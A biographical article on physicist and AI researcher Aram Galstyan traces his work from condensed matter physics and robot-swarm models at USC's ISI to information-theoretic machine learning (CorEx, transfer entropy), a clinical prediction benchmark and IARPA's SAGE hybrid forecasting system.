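# Aram Galstyan: career from physics to AI research at USC's Information Sciences Institute and Amazon

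## Physics training and first work at the Information Sciences Institute, to about 2010

Aram Galstyan trained as a physicist and researches artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Southern California's (USC) Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He has led ISI's Machine Intelligence and Data Science (MINDS) group and for a time directed its AI division, the institute's largest research division. He has also worked with Amazon, first on the voice assistant Alexa and later on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Much of his research draws on statistical physics, which uses probability to study how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts.

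### Yerevan and Utah

Galstyan earned a first degree in physics from Yerevan State University in Armenia and a doctorate in theoretical condensed matter physics from the University of Utah, according to his biography at the USC Information Sciences Institute. Condensed matter physics deals with solids and liquids, whose particles are too numerous and too close together to follow one by one. He completed the doctorate in 2000, and the American Physical Society gave him an award for an exceptional student presentation that same year, according to USC's *Viterbi Faculty Directory*.

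Galstyan's thesis, *Electronic and photonic states in inhomogeneous media* (2000), concerns electrons moving in a thin, disordered sheet of material. One part treats the integer quantum Hall effect, in which the sheet's conductance rises in equal steps in a strong magnetic field. The hard problem is to describe the transition between steps. Galstyan started from an existing model in which the electron travels along the links of a network and scatters at the nodes. He then applied a renormalization procedure, which replaces a small block of nodes with a single node that behaves like the whole block, repeats this with the larger units, and tracks which properties persist as the scale grows. This gave an approximate description of the transition, worked out partly by formula and partly by computer.

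In another part he calculated how many states are available to electrons at each energy when an electron's spin affects its motion. He used an approximation that replaces the disordered medium with a uniform one, and showed that the result becomes exact as the coupling between spin and motion grows strong. He had published on both problems with the physicist Mikhail Raikh in 1997 and 1998, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute's list of his work, *Publications* (2023). Both methods leave out detail about the individual parts to get a solvable equation, and he soon took the same approach to robots.

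### An institute that lives on sponsors

Galstyan was at ISI by 2001, when his first papers with colleagues there appeared. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Origins*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, approached Keith Uncapher of the RAND Corporation in 1972 and offered to support a new centre if he would create and lead it. The University of California at Los Angeles told him that a decision would take 15 months, while USC's trustees authorised the centre within days. It opened as a largely autonomous arm of the engineering school, located off campus at Uncapher's insistence. He wanted work more concrete than the theory common at research universities and less tied to products than corporate research, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Bridging the R&D Gap*. Cohen (2022) reports in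 *USC's Information Sciences Institute Celebrates 50 Years of Innovation* that the institute grew from three people to more than 400.

Federal agencies have remained the institute's main funders. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Sponsored Research* counts hundreds of projects for more than 15 of them, including DARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services (IARPA) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Ballon's *Better Than Ever* (2017) reports that the institute won more than $100 million in federal research awards in 2016 alone. One of these awards provided $6 million for the first phase of a project on probabilistic warnings of events such as terrorism, with optional later phases that could bring the total to $12 million. The sponsor had chosen the problem, and the researchers had to earn each later phase. Galstyan led the project with Prem Natarajan, who then headed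 the institute.

Under this arrangement, a research professor needs a sponsor for nearly every line of work, and the titles of Galstyan's papers from the 2000s seem to reflect sponsors' interests. He and the computer scientist Paul Cohen wrote about identifying covert sub-networks (2005) and, with Sinjini Mitra, about detecting hostile plans in a simulated world (2007). It is hard to tell from outside how much funders steered his research and how much he found funders for what already interested him. The mathematics was general enough to be useful to several of his funders.

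### Equations for groups of robots

His closest collaborator in these years was Kristina Lerman, an ISI researcher who much later co-wrote a survey of bias in machine learning with him. They began with the problem of getting many cheap robots to do a job together. An engineer can choose the rules for each robot, but what matters is how the group behaves. Trials with real robots are slow and expensive. Computer simulations are cheaper, but they take longer for larger groups and cover only the settings that somebody thought to try.

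*A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues, 2001) took a third approach, describing a whole group of robots with linked differential equations instead of tracking each robot. Its test case was a task in which robots pull sticks out of holes. Each stick requires two robots, but they have no means of calling each other. In a model of this kind, each equation gives the rate at which a count changes, such as the number of robots searching or the number holding a stick and waiting for help. Chemists model reacting molecules in the same way. Solving the equations takes the same amount of work for ten robots as for ten thousand, whereas simulation time grows with the group. Co-author Auke Ijspeert had already studied the task with real robots and in simulation, so the equations could be checked against existing results. The method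 is weaker for small groups, where a single chance meeting can decide the outcome and an average is a poor guide.

The approach also quantified how much robots get in each other's way, a problem that designers of such systems encounter quickly. In *Mathematical Model of Foraging in a Group of Robots* (2002), Lerman and Galstyan modelled robots that gather scattered objects. When the robots only had to collect, a larger group always collected more in total, but each robot collected less than it would have in a smaller group. In *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2006), Lerman, Jones and colleagues extended the method to robots that divide several tasks among themselves, each following rules based only on what it senses nearby. Such rules keep working when robots fail or the group grows, but they are difficult to design without some theory of what the group will do,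 which the researchers meant their model to supply.

### The minority game

The physics is plainest in *Adaptive Boolean Networks and Minority Games with Time-Dependent Capacities* (2002), which does not involve robots. In it, Galstyan and Lerman studied a simplified contest over a limited resource. The contest derives from W. Brian Arthur's puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not too full. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the puzzle to a game in 1997.

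In a game with 101 agents, each agent is a very simple decision rule that chooses in every round between staying at home (0) and going to the bar (1). The agents on the less chosen side win. Since 101 is odd, there is always a minority of at most 50, so a perfectly coordinated group would split 50 to 51 every time.

If every agent tosses a fair coin, the number who go to the bar averages 50.5, with a variance of N/4, where N is the number of agents. For 101 agents the variance is about 25, so the standard deviation is about 5. In roughly two rounds out of three, attendance falls between 46 and 55. On average only 46 or 47 agents win, so three or four winning places go unused in a typical round. Coordination could in principle reduce the variance from about 25 to 0.25. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Complex Networks of Competing Boolean Agents*, a study of a closely related game, also gives 0.25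 as the best case.

Physicists already knew that agents can do better than they would by tossing coins, without anyone directing them. In the original game, all agents see the same record of which side won the last m rounds, and each has a few fixed lookup tables that turn this record into a choice. The agents coordinate when the number of possible records, 2 to the power m, is close to the number of agents. For 101 agents, m is then six or seven.

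Galstyan and Lerman let the bar's capacity vary over time, so the winning share was no longer always one half. They also removed the public record, so each agent knew only what K other agents, picked at random at the start, had chosen in the previous round. With K = 2 there are four possible inputs (both stayed at home, both went, or one of the two mixed cases) and so 16 possible lookup tables, such as "go only if both stayed at home". Each agent received two tables at random and kept them for the whole game. After every round a table gained a point if it would have picked the winning side and lost a point if not, and the agent then played whichever table had the higher score. *Self-organized Networks of Competing Boolean Agents*, an earlier paper by Paczuski and colleagues, described a model that adapted by replacing the worst player's table with a random new one.

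The simulations used 100 to 10,000 agents and values of K from 1 to 10. In one example, 1,000 agents faced a capacity that varied smoothly between 400 and 600 places in a 500-round cycle. They were compared with random agents that knew the current capacity and went to the bar with the matching probability. By the paper's formula, those random agents would miss the target by about 16 places in a typical round. After some large initial swings, the networked agents settled and missed by considerably less, even though they never learned the capacity and saw only which side had won.

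Networks with K = 2 gave the smallest deviations at every group size compared. Networks with K below 5 still followed the changing capacity to some degree. With many inputs, the agents hardly responded to it, and attendance was much the same as with a fixed capacity. The traditional game with its public record did respond, but much less efficiently than the K = 2 network. So in a changing environment, a little local information served the group better than information everybody shared.

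Why two? The authors' explanation comes from physics. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had studied random networks of on-off elements as models of gene regulation. With fewer than two inputs per element such a network freezes into a fixed pattern, and with more than two it becomes chaotic. At two inputs it sits at the boundary, a phase transition like the one between ice and water. Galstyan and Lerman suspected that the adaptability of their agents was tied to this boundary, and they found a way to check. A network with more inputs can also be brought to the boundary if one makes the lookup tables lopsided, with more 1s than 0s or the reverse. The critical share of the commoner value is

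P = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 − 2/K).

For K = 2 this gives one half, so no lopsidedness is needed. For K = 3 it gives about 0.79, or a little over six of the eight entries in each table. In networks with K = 3, the agents shared the resource best when P was close to that value.

This is good support for the idea but falls short of an explanation. The authors said they had no analytical theory of the coordination, and their agents differ somewhat from Kauffman's elements because they can switch between tables. The typical miss also grew faster with group size than it does for random agents, so the authors expected the advantage to disappear in a large enough system. Performance decayed in long runs because a table that had done well for a long time built up such a large lead in points that its agent kept using it well after the capacity had changed. Putting upper and lower limits on the scores fixed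 this.

DARPA funded the research, with some support from the National Science Foundation. The model was proposed as a way to share resources among many machines without a central controller, which may explain DARPA's interest. Over the next three years, Galstyan and Lerman extended the work to shared computing grids and wireless sensor networks. ISI's Intelligent Systems Division gave Galstyan its research award in 2003 and 2005.

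### From agents to people

In the second half of the decade, he increasingly modelled people. In 2007 he and Paul Cohen published on cascades in networks made up of distinct communities. In a cascade, a change at one point of a network sets off changes at its neighbours and may spread from there. He, Cohen and Vahe Musoyan published a paper in 2009 on how to make influence spread as widely as possible in such networks. He and Lerman also analysed voting on Digg, a website where users promoted news stories, in 2008. By 2010 he was also writing with Greg Ver Steeg, who was still his co-author 15 years later.

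In November 2010 ISI announced a $1.4 million study of social networks led by Lerman, with Galstyan, Yu-Han Chang and the USC mathematician Alex Tartakovsky on the team. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded it through a Defense Department programme for multidisciplinary university teams, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Kristina Lerman Leads ISI Group Probing Social Networking Threats*. UCLA was the project's headquarters, and Mankin (2010), in *Kristina Lerman Team to Study of Social Networking Threats*, says the ISI group was coordinating with colleagues there. The stated reason for the work was terrorism, because extremists use social networks to recruit, spread propaganda and pass on skills. The researchers were to build models that infer how individuals and groups behave, including in networks that are partly hidden on purpose, and to test them on data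 from the field, the laboratory and the web.

The wider team, including Galstyan and Lerman, reported to the Air Force in *Inferring Structure and Forecasting Dynamics on Evolving Networks* (Brantingham, Breiger and colleagues, 2016), which has twelve authors. Its goals were to infer the structure of a network, forecast what happens on it, and predict what an intervention would do. The team claimed major progress in modelling when and where events such as crimes cluster, in detecting communities, and in describing how networks form and how information spreads through them, though this was its own assessment, written for its funder. The third goal was of most direct use to the Air Force, but the, closest work described in the summary is a set of laboratory experiments in which the team manipulated social networks.

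## Information theory and machine learning with Greg Ver Steeg and doctoral students

In his models of robots and bar-goers, Galstyan chose the rules for each agent and worked out what the group would do. In the 2010s he turned to the reverse problem of finding the structure behind a mass of measurements. He mainly used information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, which shares the concept of entropy with statistical physics. His main collaborator was Greg Ver Steeg, also a physicist.

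According to his curriculum vitae, Ver Steeg earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 2009, working on quantum information under John Preskill, and joined ISI as a postdoctoral researcher the same year. In 2012 he and Galstyan taught a USC course on physics and computation that covered topics from the statistical physics of disordered systems to machine learning. He moved to the University of California, Riverside, as an associate professor in 2023 and kept an adjunct post at USC. He still works on information measures. The bibliography *Greg Ver Steeg* includes a 2025 paper on estimating mutual information with diffusion models, which many image generators use.

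Galstyan directs ISI's MINDS group. According to the *ISI Directory*, his research is at the intersection of machine learning, information theory and statistical physics, with applications in social science, forecasting and bioinformatics. He already directed the group when he led a team in DARPA's Learning with Less Labels programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023 according to Ver Steeg's CV.

### Who influences whom on Twitter

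Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has one bit of it. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who influences whom. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011), in *Information Transfer in Social Media*, used a measure that can, called transfer entropy, which neuroscientists were already applying to brain cells:

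T(X→Y) = H(Y now | Y's past) − H(Y now | Y's past and X's past)

H is entropy, and the bar means "given". The result is positive if X's recent tweets help predict when Y will tweet, beyond what can be predicted from Y's own habits.

In simulated networks of 20 users, the method recovered every link when there was enough data or the influence was strong. The estimate dropped sharply when some tweets were missing, which was a practical problem because Twitter gave researchers only a fraction of its traffic. Ver Steeg and Galstyan therefore picked about 70,000 web links and, over three weeks in 2010, collected every tweet that contained one, a total of 3.5 million tweets by 800,000 users. They analysed only users who had posted at least ten links. They divided each user's past into three windows and recorded only whether the user had tweeted in each, which kept the number of possible histories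 down to eight.

The 20 strongest connections were all between promotional accounts, and the top pair posted identical messages within seconds of each other. This makes sense because automated accounts are very predictable, but it shows that the measure does not reliably rank people by importance. It was more useful for comparing two celebrities. The rapper Soulja Boy had six times as many followers as the Brazilian presidential candidate Marina Silva, yet their total outgoing transfer entropy was about the same because her activity predicted her followers' activity much better.

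As a check, the researchers counted how often users reposted links from someone they followed. The correlation with transfer entropy was only 0.22, though transfer entropy had been calculated from the timing of tweets alone. The paper calls transfer entropy a measure of causal relationships, which is too strong. Activity on Silva's account and a Brazilian news service's account was mutually predictive, though neither ever reposted or mentioned the other, and the researchers attributed this to the election campaign both were following. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012), also compared what users wrote and found that the predictive links helped forecast who would mention whom.

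### Correlation Explanation

Transfer entropy deals with two users at a time. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, introduced a method, CorEx for short, that deals with thousands of variables together. It starts from total correlation, a quantity that Satosi Watanabe defined in 1960:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

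The last term is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about all the variables taken together. Total correlation is zero when the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information.

Suppose three people each write down the result of the same toss of a fair coin. Each note alone has 1 bit of entropy, so their entropies add up to 3 bits. Together the notes have only 1 bit, since all three must agree. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Once the result of the toss is known, no uncertainty remains about any of the notes, so the total correlation falls to zero and the toss explains all 2 bits.

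In real data the common factor is not observed, so CorEx looks for a hidden factor Y that explains as much of the total correlation as possible, by maximising TC(X) − TC(X given Y). Y is a label that CorEx gives each row of data, such as one person's survey answers. Trying every possible labelling is impractical, because even 50 yes-or-no questions have more than a quadrillion possible sets of answers. Ver Steeg and Galstyan showed that the best labelling depends only on how each variable separately relates to the factor, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of variables.

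One factor is rarely enough, so CorEx also sorts the variables into groups and finds a factor for each group. It begins with random labels and loose group memberships. It then measures how much information each variable shares with each factor, shifts the variable towards the factor it shares the most with, and recalculates the labels. It repeats these steps until little changes. The user can then use the labels as new data to find factors behind the factors, which gives a tree.

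The most striking test used a personality survey in which about 10,000 people rated 50 statements such as "I am the life of the party". The survey's designers had written each statement to measure one of the "big five" traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. CorEx sorted the statements into exactly those five groups without being told how many there were. None of the standard methods tested did this, even though the researchers gave them the right number. Independent component analysis came closest, but it assumes that the underlying signals are independent, and personality traits are correlated. The result is good evidence that CorEx works, but weaker evidence for the theory of five traits, because the designers chose the statements to fit that theory.

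The next data set had 4,170 DNA markers from 952 people around the world. One factor matched Oceanian origin perfectly, and others nearly matched Native American origin, sub-Saharan African origin and gender. In 18,846 posts from online discussion groups, CorEx found 326 first-level factors. One picked out comic-book sales, and another identified posts from the cryptography group with 90% precision and caught 55% of them. Three factors perfectly identified individual authors. These people ended their posts with long quotations that the clean-up software had failed to remove, so the same words repeatedly appeared together. CorEx finds what is most redundant in the data, which may not interest the user.

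The method can also settle on a solution that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists. Each variable can belong to only one group, which is a poor fit for words with two meanings. The authors expected weak results on images, where successful neural networks have built-in assumptions about vision. Their comparison excluded methods designed to learn trees of hidden variables, because these were too slow for data of this size.

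Researchers have nonetheless kept using CorEx. Ver Steeg's overview *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) describes uses in biology, brain imaging, language and finance. It reports that when there were many shares and few observations, a linear version was better than leading methods at estimating how share prices move together. Users can also guide the topic-finding version by supplying words. In *Exploring Public Attention in the Circular Economy through Topic Modelling* (2024), the researchers gave it "reduce", "reuse" and "recycle" as starting points to find related words.

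### The students

Much of the later work came from doctoral students. Ver Steeg's CV, from about the start of 2024, lists the doctoral students he advised or co-advised, including the nine below.

| Student | Doctorate | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Shuyang Gao | 2018 | Neural-network versions of CorEx |
| David Kale | 2018 | Prediction from clinical records |
| Daniel Moyer | 2019 | Models that ignore a chosen factor, such as which scanner made a brain image |
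| Robert Brekelmans | 2022 | Probabilistic inference with ideas from thermodynamics |
| Sami Abu-El-Haija | 2022 | Learning on networks |
| Hrayr Harutyunyan | 2023 | Information and generalization in neural networks |
| Umang Gupta | 2023 | Brain imaging, fairness, and private tuning of language models |
| Myrl Marmarelis | expected 2024 | Causal effects when a hidden factor may distort the data |
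| Neal Lawton | expected 2024 | Cheaper ways to adapt large models |

All nine have also published with Galstyan, which is evidence that they worked with him but not that he was their formal adviser. Elan Markowitz, who works on knowledge graphs, is not on Ver Steeg's list but has published with both men since 2021.

### Predicting what happens in intensive care

By the late 2010s many groups were training neural networks on hospital records, but they used different patients and task definitions, so nobody could compare the results. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a shared benchmark. The team selected 42,276 stays by 33,798 adult patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The data covered 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the team set aside 15%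 of the patients for testing.

The benchmark has four tasks. A model must predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient will die in hospital, which happened in 13% of eligible stays. Every hour, it must predict whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours and how much longer the stay will last. It must also identify which of 25 conditions the patient had, using the record of the whole stay.

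For all tasks except length of stay, the main score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The team compared simple linear models with LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps. The LSTMs did better on every task, although in predicting death in hospital, three of the six LSTM variants had no statistically significant lead.

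The best model for predicting death hour by hour scored about 0.91. It often signalled danger days ahead, but for many patients it did so only in the last few hours, and for a few not at all. The researchers concluded that even a model with such a score "can make trivial mistakes". Scores for the 25 conditions averaged 0.776, ranging from 0.683 for ordinary high blood pressure to 0.909 for acute conditions such as stroke. Results were worst for length of stay, which the researchers suspected was partly because a three-day stay is hard to tell from a four-day one. When the task was simply to predict on the first day whether a stay would exceed a week, the score was 0.84, close to the 0.85 and 0.86 another group had reported on larger private data sets.

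The hourly task was meant to detect rapid deterioration, but the records don't clearly label it, so the team used death within 24 hours instead. Because the diagnoses come from billing codes without times, the models identify conditions only in retrospect. All the records come from a single hospital system. *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* later offered similar tasks with data from many hospitals.

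Other researchers used the benchmark before its formal publication because an early version had been online for two years. One later paper, *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, raises doubts about how much the neural networks add. It describes small models that a doctor could read, which averaged 0.72 on the same 25 conditions. The LSTMs scored only slightly higher, although they were about 10,000 times larger.

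### What single examples cannot guarantee

Harutyunyan's other main subject was generalization, or why a model trained on some examples also works on new ones. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and on its training data. Information theory offers a way to limit this gap. A model that retains little information about its training examples cannot have memorised them, so the gap should be small.

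Earlier researchers had sharpened this idea by measuring the information that a model W contains about one training example Zᵢ at a time. With n examples, and with σ describing how widely the loss (the error on one example) varies, their bound is

|average gap| ≤ (1/n) × Σᵢ √(2σ² I(W; Zᵢ))

where I is mutual information. The average here runs over many possible training sets. A practitioner has one training set and one model, and a gap of +0.5 in half of all cases and −0.5 in the other half averages to zero. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, proved that information about single examples cannot rule out this situation.

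They did so by constructing an artificial learner. In a small version, the data are the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, and the training set is four of them. The learner outputs a random division of all 1,024 strings into 256 groups of four, one of which must be the training set. The loss on a string is 1 if the total number of 1s in its group is odd, and 0 if it is even.

All four training strings are in the same group, so they have the same loss and the training error is either 0 or 1. The error on new data is close to one half, because about half of the groups are odd. The two errors therefore differ by about one half almost every time. Yet the division contains exactly zero information about any single training example, because every string is in some group and nothing marks the group that came from training.

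This rules out any general guarantee based only on information about single examples, whether for a particular training set or a particular trained model. It also explains why specialists in PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family of guarantees for a given training set, had never found one based only on such information. The older bound on the average gap still holds.

Information about pairs of examples is enough. In the small version, anyone who has the division and one training string knows that the second is one of just three others, which supplies about 8.4 of its 10 bits. For losses between 0 and 1, the authors proved that

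average squared gap ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) × Σᵢ≠ₖ √(2 I(W; Zᵢ, Zₖ))

Pairs appear because squaring a sum over examples multiplies its terms two at a time. Squaring also stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling. The paper did not claim that this bound is the tightest possible.

The authors acknowledged that the learner is contrived. Its training error is sometimes higher than its error on new data, which is rare in practice. If that never happened, single examples would be enough to bound the average size of the gap between the two errors. Useful bounds of the simpler kind may therefore still exist for specific training methods. The proof became a chapter of Harutyunyan's dissertation, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023). *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) builds partly on his earlier bounds, which measure the information in a model's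 predictions instead of its internal weights.

### Researchers in Armenia

Hrant Khachatrian, the second author of the clinical benchmark, worked at Yerevan State University, where Galstyan had studied, and at YerevaNN, a machine learning laboratory in Yerevan. In 2019 he and Galstyan also published BioRelEx, a benchmark for extracting relations between biological entities from text, with a largely Armenian team that included Tigran Galstyan of YerevaNN. According to Tigran's website, Aram Galstyan supervised his work on that project, but Arnak Dalalyan was his doctoral adviser.

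The two Galstyans, Khachatrian and Ver Steeg later studied how models perform on data from a different source than their training data. They published a workshop paper in 2020 on classifiers that remain accurate under such changes and, with Harutyunyan, a conference paper in 2022 on how methods designed for the problem fail.

### Reading a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Inception, director, Christopher Nolan". A programmer must turn these facts into text to give them to a language model, and most had assumed that the format made little difference. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya et al., 2025), which Ver Steeg and Galstyan co-authored, tested this assumption on seven models and five formats. Each question came with 200 facts about countries past and present. The five tasks were to check a fact, find the shortest chain between two entities,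 do two kinds of counting, and name the entity with the most links.

The choice of format changed a model's overall score by up to 17.5 percentage points. JSON, a common data format that groups the facts about each entity, did best, with an average of 42% correct. A plain list of facts came close and used far less text. The worst format, JSON-LD, averaged 34% and took about five times as much text as the plain list. But no format was best for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.5% at naming the most connected entity when given RDF Turtle, the second-worst format on average.

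Replacing country names with invented ones changed the overall score by only 0.2 points, so the models were using the supplied facts rather than memory. The models are now about two years old, and their scores are of little use for judging current systems. The test also used only one graph and counted only exact matches as correct.

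## Directing the AI division, the forecasting project and the survey of bias

Galstyan ran ISI's AI division for about two years. Around the same time, he led a large forecasting project for IARPA and co-wrote a survey of bias in machine learning that researchers still cite.

### Two years as director

The AI division used to be called the Intelligent Systems Division. Yigal Arens directed it from 2007 to 2017, while it grew from about 80 people to 150, as Bhagi reports in *USC ISI Senior Director Honored with AAAI Senior Member Status* (2020). Craig Knoblock directed the division before he took charge of ISI, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Executive Leadership*. He became ISI's interim executive director in mid-2018, according to the institute's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), and Galstyan seems to have succeeded Knoblock at the division.

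Galstyan was division director by February 2019, when he congratulated two colleagues in USC Viterbi's *USC ISI Researchers Receive Amazon Research Awards* (2019). USC Information Sciences Institute's *2020 Annual Report* (2020) gives his term as 2019 through 2020 but already lists Pedro Szekely as director, so the handover probably came late in 2020. Szekely still held the post in 2021. Arens then returned as acting director, according to the institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). ISI was advertising for a permanent director in November 2022, and Adam Russell started on July 10, 2023.

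At the end of Galstyan's term, the division had 151 people: 28 researchers, 3 postdocs, 11 programmers, 66 doctoral students, 38 master's students and 5 administrative assistants. By 2023 it had over 170.

The director reports to the head of ISI and oversees the division's research. The job also includes finding new sources of funding, recruiting and mentoring staff, and long-term planning, according to ISI's advertisement for the post, *Director of the Artificial Intelligence Division*. Russell is a social anthropologist, but he knew the institute's funders well from managing research programmes at IARPA and DARPA. Knoblock called this experience "extremely beneficial" in Cohen's *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute's Artificial Intelligence Division* (2023).

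Galstyan kept running his own projects while he was director. One was his team's work for DARPA's Learning with Less Labels programme, which looked for ways to train models with only a few labelled examples. His largest project was about forecasting.

### SAGE, a forecasting system

In 2017 ISI won a four-year, multimillion-dollar grant under IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, according to Mesch's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). The programme tested whether people and statistical models together could forecast world events better than people alone. Galstyan led the ISI team, which built a system called SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). One of his main colleagues was Fred Morstatter, an ISI computer scientist who also worked on the bias survey. Morstatter was a research assistant professor at USC by 2020, and by 2023 he also led a research team in the AI division.

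SAGE's questions were multiple-choice, such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi in November 2019, or whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged military attack before February 1, 2019. The Pakistan example is from *SAGE* (2019), by Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues. Most of what follows comes from the project's main paper, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* by Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), which lists Galstyan last of 29 authors.

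The programme recruited members of the public as forecasters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. After choosing a question, a forecaster saw its exact wording and the source that would settle it. Some forecasters also saw a chart of past values, with or without a machine forecast. Each forecaster then set a slider for every possible answer so that the total was 100%. Forecasters could also explain their reasoning and comment on other people's.

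About 45% of the questions concerned a number with a published history, such as an exchange rate. For these, software used the question's wording to find the right data, then projected the data forward to get a probability for each answer. The main model, ARIMA, predicts the next value from recent values and its own recent errors. The team later averaged its forecasts with those of exponential smoothing, which gives the newest values the most weight. This average clearly beat a recurrent neural network, a more complex type of model that includes the LSTMs in the clinical benchmark. New data sources sometimes arrived only hours before the questions that used them, which left no time to build specialised models.

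The other questions, such as whether a leader would resign, had no obvious data series. The team built special models for some of them and used records of similar past events for others, but these models covered few questions or performed poorly.

The software then combined the forecasts, keeping only the newest 40% of the human ones on each question and giving the latest the most weight. It also gave more weight to people who had been accurate before, who revised often in small steps, or who wrote longer explanations with sources and figures. By the end of the trial it was also moving the combined forecast slightly towards 0% or 100%, because averages of many forecasts tend not to be extreme enough.

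In the most accurate version, a machine forecast had the same weight as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series, and the same weight as four on other questions. It therefore affected the combined forecast most when few people had answered. For example, if the machine forecast for a question with a data series is 80% and every human forecast is 60%, the combined forecast, leaving out the other adjustments, is 70% with eight average forecasters and about 63% with 40.

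### Scoring the forecasts

The programme's testers used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. The basic version is

Brier score = Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer turned out to be right and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

Take a yes-or-no question about an event that does happen. A forecaster who said 80% gave the other 20% to "no", and so scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the event had not happened, the first forecaster would have scored 1.28 and the second still 0.50. (Some authors count only one of the two terms, which halves these numbers.)

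Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and a worse 0.60 from claiming to be certain. The testers averaged the score over all the days a question was open, so an early correct forecast counted for more than a late one. They used a variant of the formula for questions whose answers have a natural order, such as price ranges.

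### How much the machines helped

The main trial ran from April to November 2019, with 398 questions and 1,085 forecasters. The SAGE team had 547 of the forecasters and split them at random into three groups. The first group saw past data, the second also saw a machine forecast, and the third saw both and could change the model's settings. Charts were available for only 177 questions. The other 538 forecasters, a comparison group, used a separate website run by the testers that had neither charts nor machine forecasts.

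SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 on average, about 10% better than the best human-only method's 0.3398 (lower scores are better). On a single yes-or-no question, this is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 61% chance and giving it 59%. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* also reports a 10% gain for the programme. The researchers described the gains as consistent but modest.

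It is less clear that the machines caused the improvement. SAGE's best method also used the comparison group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people as the human-only method. The researchers later recalculated the scores to see where the improvement came from. SAGE's way of combining forecasts, applied to the comparison group alone, produced about 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts directly supplied the last 3%.

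That figure probably understates the machines' contribution, because many of SAGE's forecasters had seen a machine forecast before making their own. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of groups who could see machine forecasts were 6% better. Adding machine forecasts directly to the combination improved scores by 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant by itself.

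Machine forecasts did not help the typical forecaster either. After adjustment for question difficulty, the comparison group's average score was slightly better than that of any of the three SAGE groups. Only the most skilled forecasters did better when shown a machine forecast. The team had let one group adjust the model because earlier research found that people distrust algorithms less when they have some control over them, but participants rarely used the settings.

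There is better evidence that SAGE could save labour. When the researchers removed forecasters at random in a simulation, the combined forecasts lost less accuracy if they included machine forecasts. In another simulation, they dropped the least accurate people as results came in and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This used 38% of the human forecasts and improved the score from 0.397 to 0.375. Both simulations reused old data, so they show only what might have worked. SAGE also gave a half-hour training course to a random selection of forecasters, which improved their accuracy by about half a standard deviation.

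The researchers blamed most of the bad machine forecasts on bad data. Some official sources revised past figures when they published new ones, and the team had tried to cover as many questions as possible, even when the data fit poorly. They concluded that covering fewer questions well would have been better.

In February 2020, Mesch quoted Galstyan as saying, "We're outperforming what has been done in the past." The overall scores support him. In the same article, Morstatter gave the example that SAGE's forecasters had correctly predicted in April 2019 that North Korea would test a missile before July. That is weaker evidence, because even poor forecasters get some questions right.

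SAGE's main models used numerical data and could not process news articles. In 2021, Galstyan and some of his colleagues began to address this with ForecastQA, a test in which models answer questions about events using news articles published before those events. In 2026, language models can process the news and estimate the probability of such events themselves.

### How bias passes between data, algorithms and users

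*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* came out in August 2019, during Galstyan's first year as director, with funding from DARPA. Its five authors, Ninareh Mehrabi, Morstatter, Nripsuta Saxena, Kristina Lerman and Galstyan, were all at ISI. Mehrabi, the lead author, was then a doctoral student and later wrote papers with Galstyan at Amazon. By 2020 the AI division listed fairness among its research areas, which it had not done in 2019. Another of Mehrabi's doctoral projects with Galstyan and Morstatter showed that software for finding people's names in text missed female names more often than male ones.

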